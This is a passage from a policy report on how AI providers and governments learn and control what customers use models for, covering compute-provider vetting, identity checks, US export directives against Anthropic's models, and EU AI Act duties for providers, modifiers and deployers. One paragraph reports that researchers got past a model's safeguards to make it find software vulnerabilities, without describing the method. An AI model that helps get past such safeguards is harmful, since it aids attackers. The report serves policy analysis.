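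The compute provider would check these against government registries, keep records of whom it accepted and refused, and watch for changes such as a customer buying far more than its stated project needs. It would report customers who fit a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear sources of funding, and requesting much more computing power than the leading models need.

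The scheme has an advantage over controls on chips because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has shipped. An obvious weakness is that a developer could spread a project across several cloud companies, which is known as structuring, and US antitrust law may limit how much those companies can tell one another.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some cloud services technically prevent the cloud company from seeing customers' data. The number of chips and the way they are networked can help distinguish training a model from running one, but they don't show whether the finished model will be used in hospitals or in missiles.

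### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar aim, limited to foreign customers. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of those customers and their beneficial owners, and to make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

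The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The duty to identify customers rests on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

Both schemes would miss most repurposing, because putting a finished model to a new use takes very little computing power. The makers of ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 dialogue records. If each record ran to 500 tokens (word fragments), one pass through them would take about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly one five-millionth of what GPT-4's training took. Even Meta's original training of a model that size, on about a trillion tokens, would have used only about 1/250 of the threshold amount.

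Using a model takes even less computing power. Suppose the strike cell's request to rank twelve vehicles involves 2,000 tokens and a model with 100 billion parameters. The cell would have to send about 50 billion such requests to reach the threshold. Egan and Heim limit their proposal to the development of models and leave the computing power used to run them to later work.

### Checks by the companies that sell models

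Model providers can check customers when they ask for access, regardless of the amount of computing power involved. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require verification from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. Somebody at the organisation has to present a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, but verification does not require customers to say what they want the model for.

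Access programmes for computer security come closer to checking how a model will be used. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offers fuller capabilities to vetted security workers, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners a model for defensive work with fewer safeguards than the public version. A customer's profession is better evidence of their purpose than their identity is, but it isn't conclusive, because security testers and criminal hackers use many of the same techniques, and some people have worked as both. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that some researchers in these programmes don't know exactly what kind of access they have received.

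Anthropic already refused to sell in China and some other countries, but companies from those places could buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it began barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation operates. One of its reasons was that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services.

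This applies to AI the check that banks use to find a customer's beneficial owner. It is a sensible way to keep a model from a particular government, but a crude guide to how the model will be used. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that wants to translate restaurant menus fails the check, while a locally owned firm that wants to build surveillance software passes. A determined customer may also evade it.

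### The US government's part in choosing customers

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who got their most powerful models first. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the government a part in that choice. The order requires officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using classified tests of how well models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

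Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The government has not published the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it.

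Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's likely legal basis as a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never applied one to every foreigner in the world.

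Anthropic could not comply selectively because, as it later explained, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown showed how little Anthropic knew about its customers, though there had been no obvious reason to ask them for proof of citizenship before helping with everyday tasks. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy so that it could collect nationality data.

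Nationality was also an odd thing to check. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities, but an American criminal could have used the same method. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments first.

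In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies took part in the preview.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". After further government testing, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official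 then denied that anyone had cleared the release, saying in Axios's *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official may well be right about the law, but OpenAI sent in its customer list two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so the company probably did not feel free to ignore the government's answer. It is not clear from these accounts whether officials rejected any customer.

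The government finished the voluntary framework in August and went over it with leading AI companies. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders do not know who counts as a trusted partner, or whether partners must say what they will use a model for.

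### Why a verified customer can still surprise its provider

A provider that had verified both the relief agency and the strike cell would know which of the two vehicle rankings was for the charity. But if the army's supply corps sent the same request to plan fuel deliveries for its own lorries, identity checks would not distinguish this harmless use from the strike cell's, because both requests would come from the same verified customer, the army.

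Knowing that a customer is a defence ministry rules out very few uses, because these ministries run hospitals and payrolls as well as air strikes. The best real example is the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft knew the ministry was its customer, but still learned from a newspaper that one of the ministry's units was using Microsoft's services to store phone calls.

A customer's identity is much stronger evidence of how it will use a model when the customer is specialised, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a small veterinary practice or a water company. Identity alone is enough when the provider objects to the customer itself, whatever the use, as with a company under sanctions.

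A reseller can pass every identity check without the provider learning anything about the people who use the model. When the Pentagon tried OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI's customer was Microsoft, so a check on that customer would have identified only Microsoft. A provider can ask a reseller to verify the reseller's own customers, as the Commerce rule would have required for foreign resellers of cloud services. But the reseller may not want to share its client list, since the provider could start selling to those clients directly.

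Criminals can also use a verified customer's identity. The allegedly stolen credentials in Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit belonged to real customers, who would have passed an identity check.

### Asking what the purchase is for

Export control officials have long faced a similar difficulty with machine tools, chemicals and electronics that have both civilian and military uses. They check who the buyer is and ask what the goods are for. A buyer may have to sign an end-use statement, which names the final user and describes the intended use. The exporter's government can make the licence depend on that description. Officials may visit the buyer before shipment to see whether the stated use is plausible, and again afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be.

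Such visits need the cooperation of the buyer's government, which may refuse. Under a policy from October 2022, the US Commerce Department gives a foreign government 60 days to allow a check. After that, Commerce can put the buyer on a list that makes further exports harder. If the government keeps refusing, the department can move the buyer to a much stricter list. It does not have to prove that the buyer misused anything.

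An end-use statement would give an AI provider a specific promise by a named person, which it usually lacks. A statement that said only "defence purposes" would be useless. If it said "translation of supply manuals, by the logistics directorate", a later report that the model was used for targeting would plainly contradict it, and the provider would not have to argue about what its acceptable-use policy meant. If Microsoft had held such a specific statement for the Israeli unit's storage, it could have asked the ministry to explain the mismatch as soon as the Guardian's story appeared.

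A customer's statement of how a product will be used is much easier to adapt to AI than the later inspection that makes people take the statement seriously. An inspector can find a lathe by its serial number, and a lathe set up for tractor parts is at least inconvenient to convert. A language model can summarise manuals and, an hour later, rank military targets without any visible change. The inspector would therefore have to examine a record of requests, which on a closed military network belongs to the customer and is probably secret.

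### Objections to choosing customers

Identity checks collect sensitive information, and when a model provider runs them, they link that information to what people write. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner has good reason not to want a passport number on the same account. Egan and Heim's scheme largely avoids this problem because it covers a few very large customers and does not require anyone to read their data. A model provider could similarly reserve strict checks for its most dangerous capabilities. It could also have a separate firm inspect the documents and pass on only the result, though that firm would then be a target for hackers.

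Restrictions on access are already harming people they exclude. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the June directive, alleging that its business was significantly harmed when its Canadian teams lost access. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 preview kept its best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Smaller companies also had less chance to influence the August framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview.

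These interruptions were short. The wait for GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. The executive order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to powerful models where appropriate. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than the public. Its complaint is about who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what rejected applicants can do about it. A company that depends on a model for its daily work will also care more about how much notice it gets of the next interruption than about how long interruptions last on average, and HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

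Strict checks may push customers to open-weight models, which they can use without identifying themselves. RUSI expects countries outside the US to rely more on these models after seeing users lose Fable 5 overnight, and notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are already the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. RUSI judges that closed models still lead in the hardest kinds of cyberattack, so checks on those models can still keep some capabilities from attackers. For ordinary work, the checks may withhold little. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that had led the government to restrict Fable 5. The strike cell could rank vehicles with a model well below the frontier, and when a customer switches to downloaded weights, the provider loses whatever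 view it had of that customer's use.

The objection about political control is harder to answer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, the government secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The article offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the criteria and the list of partners are both secret.

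Most of the critics accept that the government should have some such power. The Center for American Progress thinks the June restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On the day it lost its two best models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Under the present arrangement, a company that officials leave off the list cannot show that it met the criteria, because it cannot read them.

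## What does EU law ask of providers, modifiers and deployers?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives separate duties to the company that makes a general-purpose model, the company that builds an AI system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. Model providers have to describe their models and, for the most powerful ones, manage society-wide risks. They don't have to find out what each customer is doing. Duties that depend on the use, including human oversight, fall on whoever builds or uses a system for a high-risk purpose. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 or later. The Act does not cover purely military use.

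| Who | Main duties | What it has to know about use | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content (Article 53) | The tasks it intends and its own acceptable-use policy | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Broad risks, and serious incidents that come to its notice | Since August 2025 |
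| Modifier above the one-third line | A model provider's duties, partly limited to the modification | The same as the original provider | Since August 2025 |
| Modifier below the line | None as a model provider | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Whoever turns a system to a high-risk purpose | Those of a high-risk system's provider (Articles 16 and 25) | The purpose it has chosen | December 2027 or August 2028 |
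| Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversight, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Its own use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Army using a system only for military purposes | None under the Act | Nothing | Not applicable |

### Documentation for downstream providers

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The provider must also give downstream providers documentation that helps them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. They include:

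- the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, and the types of AI system that can incorporate it
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the model's architecture, number of parameters, and formats for inputs and outputs
- the instructions and tools that a developer needs to integrate it
- information about the training data, such as its type and origin.

A provider can write the documentation required by Annex XII before it has any customers. A software firm building a note-taking assistant for hospitals, for example, should be able to learn from it how much text the model accepts and whether the acceptable-use policy allows medical work. Annex XII does not ask for information about which firms have integrated the model or what their customers do with it. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, but Article 53 does not require it to find out whether a hospital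 has started using the assistant for diagnoses.

The provider must disclose its acceptable-use policy but, as Klyman noted, need not enforce it. The downstream firm at least learns which uses the provider forbids. Disclosure would have helped with the confusion over whether OpenAI's ban on military use covered its models on Microsoft's cloud, but only if the documentation had also stated whose policy applied to Microsoft's customers.

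### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations qualifies. According to the European Commission, Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to reduce systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

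The risks a provider must assess include those from the model's use. This duty concerns risks at the level of the whole EU and does not require the provider to investigate its customers. For example, a provider can test whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen, and add safeguards if it would, without knowing which of its users are novices with access to a laboratory.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign. A provider that does not sign has to show the AI Office that its own measures are adequate, and may get more requests for information.

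The Code's safety and security chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It asks signatories to monitor their models after release and suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and code repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A company that runs its own product on its model is expected to monitor the model there. For products built by other firms, most of the suggested methods rely on people volunteering information or on public evidence.

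Signatories also look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers. This is realistic, since journalists and researchers uncovered most of the known cases of forbidden or unknown use. A Meta employee who followed this advice might have found the paper on ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, before Reuters did.

The Code sets a deadline for a first report to the AI Office that depends on the harm:

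| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The ten-day period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If a hospital's note-taking assistant leaves an allergy out of a summary and the patient dies, the hospital may blame the doctor who relied on the summary, or complain to the firm that sold the assistant. If neither the hospital nor the firm tells the model's provider, the ten days never begin. A provider that keeps no customer data can therefore comply with the deadline while missing most of the incidents.

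Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office treats any incident or malfunction of a model as a "serious incident" if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms. This broad definition helps only when somebody can trace the incident to the model.

### Exemptions for open models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for authorities or supply documentation to downstream providers. Those based outside the EU also do not need a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so providers of the largest open models have the same duties under Article 55 as providers of closed ones. They must track incidents, for example, although they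 have no logs of how people use the downloaded copies.

To qualify as open source, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider cannot charge for the model directly or indirectly, for example by making it free for academic use but charging for commercial use. Many models that people call open would fail this test. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research, or that require special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission.

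These conditions partly conflict with controlling use through a licence, because they give a developer that wants the exemption a reason to forbid fewer uses. Under the guidelines, an open licence must generally permit use for any purpose. It may still include specific safety terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A ban on building biological weapons would presumably qualify. A ban on all military use is harder to judge, because it would also stop an army from using the model to translate supply manuals.

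Identity checks on downloads can also put the exemption at risk. The Commission allows providers to verify users for safety and security, but not if the checks discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as a form of payment unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security. A developer could therefore ask who is downloading a model, but would risk losing the exemption if it refused everyone from China or used the list for marketing.

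### The one-third test for modifiers

Many organisations train a model further before they use it. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model, so the Commission's guidelines supply a test. A modifier becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

For a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the calculation is:

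5 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>

A company that fine-tunes the model with 10<sup>21</sup> operations uses about 1/17,000 of this threshold, but it can still change the model a great deal. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so 10<sup>21</sup> operations would train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens, or more than ten thousand long books. A defence contractor could therefore train the model on a large library of targeting manuals without becoming a model provider.

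ChatBIT's extra training was also far below the line. If its makers used the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, trained on about a trillion tokens, Meta used roughly 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train it, and the line would be at about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The estimate given earlier for ChatBIT's extra training, 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, is more than 6,000 times smaller. That Llama model would also fall short of the Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model, which is more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, although the Commission allows exceptions for smaller models that can do a wide range of tasks.

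A modifier often doesn't know how much computing power went into training the original model, because the provider has not published the figure. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, it compares the computing power used for its modification with a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations) when the original is a systemic-risk model, and with a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to modify the model in the worked example would be a provider if it could not find out the original figure, but not if it could.

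It may also be unclear who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the new weights usually stay on the provider's servers. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, so the original provider could qualify even if the customer chose all the training data.

A company that modifies a model enough to become a provider has to document only its modification and the data it used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

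The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computing power for a larger model. It reasons that a modification above the threshold is likely to change the model's capabilities or risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may revise its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

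The test is a reasonable way to decide who should write a new model's documentation, but computing power is a poor measure of whether a model's use has changed. A new prompt can turn a model that summarises meetings into one that rates job applicants without using any training compute.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act covers changes of use, but for AI systems rather than models. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who makes an existing system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. This applies regardless of how much training the change involves.

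Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot and writes a prompt telling it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the chatbot's maker had excluded hiring from the chatbot's intended purpose, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. It would then have the heavy duties of setting up risk management, writing technical documentation, making human oversight possible, and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

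The chatbot's maker then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the employer comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified what this involves. The maker must hand over enough documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the employer targeted access for testing. It can be fined if it fails to help.

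However, the maker does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot used in recruitment. But it also gives other makers a reason to add the same ban to their terms as a precaution, which would leave the employer to document a system whose internals it cannot inspect.

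The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, would make it harder for a provider to rely on a sentence excluding high-risk uses. According to the passage quoted in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026), a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider's terms, manuals and advertising describe it as suitable for almost any task or setting and do not consistently rule those uses out. This is the stricter of the two readings that lawyers had proposed for general-purpose AI.

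Law firms differ slightly on the effect of the draft guidelines. DLA Piper (2026) reads them as creating a presumption that widely marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that a carve-out in the terms of service may not be enough. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) adds that foreseeable misuse alone does not become part of the intended purpose. A provider that consistently forbids using its system for recruitment would not become responsible for that use just because it could foresee that some employers would ignore the ban.

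Under the draft, the duties in the hiring example depend on what the chatbot's maker wrote and advertised:

| How the maker presents the chatbot | Provider of the high-risk system | Employer's position |
|---|---|---|
| As suitable for hiring, or for almost anything | The maker | Deployer |
| Consistently excludes high-risk uses | The employer, once it changes the purpose | Provider and deployer, with no right to the maker's help under Article 25(2) |

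The maker does not have to know that this employer exists in either case. It has to decide which uses it supports and ensure that its sales staff do not promote uses its legal terms exclude. The draft might improve oversight if it leads some companies to build properly documented products for hiring. Others may exclude every high-risk use and still sell a chatbot that can rank applicants well.

Article 25 is also unclear about small or informal changes. A hospital that tells its staff to use a note-taking assistant for diagnoses has plainly changed the assistant's purpose. But if one nurse starts using it that way on their own initiative, it isn't obvious that the hospital has changed the purpose, and its managers may not know.

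### Agreements with the model's supplier

Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring that a model provider be told how its model is used. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model for that system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. To sign one, a model provider would normally have to learn that its customer was building, say, a recruitment tool.

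The model provider might still learn very little about who used the tool. One agreement could cover a product that the customer sells to a thousand employers, and the provider might deal with that customer only through a reseller. The article does not require the customer to report each sale.

The requirement for a written agreement is hard to apply to open models. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but expressly excludes general-purpose models. A firm that downloads a model and builds a recruitment tool on it would therefore need a written agreement with a developer that does not know the firm exists. A public licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to describe the help that a particular recruitment tool needs.

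### What deployers must do

Article 26 gives the deployer of a high-risk system the duties that depend most on context. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, make sure its input data are relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

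If the deployer discovers a serious incident, it must immediately tell the system's provider and then the authorities. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. These rules pass on information about use that a distant model provider lacks, but they send it to the provider of the system. That provider may be a small software firm, and the Act does not expressly require it to inform the company whose model it uses.

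This division of duties makes sense in principle because the deployer knows what it is using the system for. It works less well when the deployer doesn't realise that its use is high-risk. An employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot it thinks of as office software will not keep logs or appoint anyone to oversee it, and an inspector a year later may find no record of which applicants the chatbot ranked.

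### A ban that depends on the provider's safeguards

The Omnibus can also make a provider responsible for misuse that it cannot see. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

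The provider must take account of foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The European Union adjusts this duty to the provider's degree of control. The law's explanatory recitals suggest that a provider that runs its system through a website could track and report misuse. Under the recitals, authorities considering corrective measures should take into account how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

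This approach suits intimate images because a classifier can often detect them from the output alone, although it cannot check whether the person shown consented. It would be harder to apply to targeting, where the output might be an ordinary list of vehicles.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. Recital 24 justifies it mainly on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The 2026 amendments left the exclusion unchanged.

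What matters is the purpose, so the same software can move in and out of the Act:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only to armies, for military use | No |
| A company sells one system to armies and to hospitals | Yes, to the company; the army's military use stays outside |
| An army uses a civilian system to plan strikes | Not to that use |
| An army lends its system to the police for law enforcement | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

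The EU's AI Act treats the two requests to rank vehicles at a river crossing differently. If a European relief agency ranks its lorries to organise unloading, the use is probably not on the high-risk list, so no detailed oversight duties apply. If a European army ranks vehicles to choose a target, the Act does not apply, though the strike cell may have duties under other law. An ambulance service that used the same model to decide which emergency to send a crew to first would have to meet the full high-risk requirements, because the Act lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use.

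The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so it leaves open what a model's provider must still do when an army is the final user. The answer is fairly clear for a model that is also on sale to the public. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin when the provider puts the model on the EU market, before anyone uses it, so the provider must still write its documentation and test for systemic risks even if one of its customers is military.

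It is less clear whether those duties still apply once the model runs on the army's network. Suppose a targeting system built on a commercial model misidentifies a truck and kills its driver. On the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident", a malfunction of the model has led to a death, so the provider would have to report it. An army would reply that its system is outside the Act, so an incident involving that system must be too. The documentation duty has a similar gap. Article 53 is meant to help builders of AI systems comply with the Act, but a contractor that builds only for the military has no obligations under it.

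A version made only for a defence customer is an even harder case. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exclude it, because it is a model. The European Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model throughout its life, so the duties attached to a public model could apply to a military version trained from it. But Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and governments would probably object if the AI Office asked for documents about a model on a secret network. The literal reading seems stronger for documentation the company already keeps on the public model than for anything that would reveal how an army uses its version.

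In practice, the provider might not know it had anything to report. If it supplied the model on terms like those for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that runs on US classified networks, it could not see the prompts and would learn of the driver's death only from the army or the press.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

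The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them but did not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

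The AI Office could learn a lot from the question about monitoring, including what share of a company's traffic runs under zero data retention or through resellers that handle the data themselves. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

Under Article 89, a downstream provider, meaning a firm that builds on a model, can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons, and the Office has opened a reporting channel for it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists documentation, copyright and cybersecurity among the possible grounds. A firm that never received the Annex XII documentation could therefore complain, although it might hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. The channel is for failings by the model's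 provider, so the provider would not learn about a customer's misuse through it. The AI Office also has a complaint tool for the public and another for whistleblowers.

Supervision of how people use AI remains divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. For those systems, the Office can inspect premises in the EU and order a company to keep data needed for an investigation. A hospital or employer that uses another company's system generally answers to a national authority. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

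### The postponed duties

The rules that fit oversight to the context of use were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay applies to Article 14 on human oversight, Article 25 on changes of purpose and Article 26 on deployers. EU lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that enforcing the rules without them would have raised costs.

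Some rules already apply to deployers. They must not use AI for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and they must label deepfakes. They must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, taking into account the context in which they use it. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots now have to tell people they are talking to a machine. None of these rules requires an employer to have a competent person check a ranking of job applicants, though other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, may restrict how the employer uses the ranking.

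If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply to it, and to later copies of the same design, only once the design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while a competitor's identical tool released two months later would have to comply immediately. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

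## Who sets and enforces the limits when armed forces use a commercial model?

Armed forces have to obey the laws of war and their own government's policies, whichever company made their software. But most of the specific rules concern weapons, and a language model that suggests which vehicle to hit is not clearly a weapon. Providers have tried to fill part of this gap with limits in their contracts. In 2026 the US Department of War rejected two such limits from Anthropic and excluded the company. Two courts then disagreed about whether the department could do so.

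### Rules on weapons and human control

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind? | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | A legal check before a state adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Yes, for states that joined the protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes, inside the Department, which can change it | Mostly not, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
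| UN working draft on autonomous weapons (2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No | No, if a person selects the target |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its defense department's policy requires legal reviews of its weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether advisory software counts as a "means or method of warfare".

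Legal review of weapons suits a missile better than a language model, because a missile's purpose is clear when lawyers examine it. An army could approve a model for translating supply manuals and later use it to rank targets, with no new purchase to prompt a second review. States also review their own weapons and seldom publish the results.

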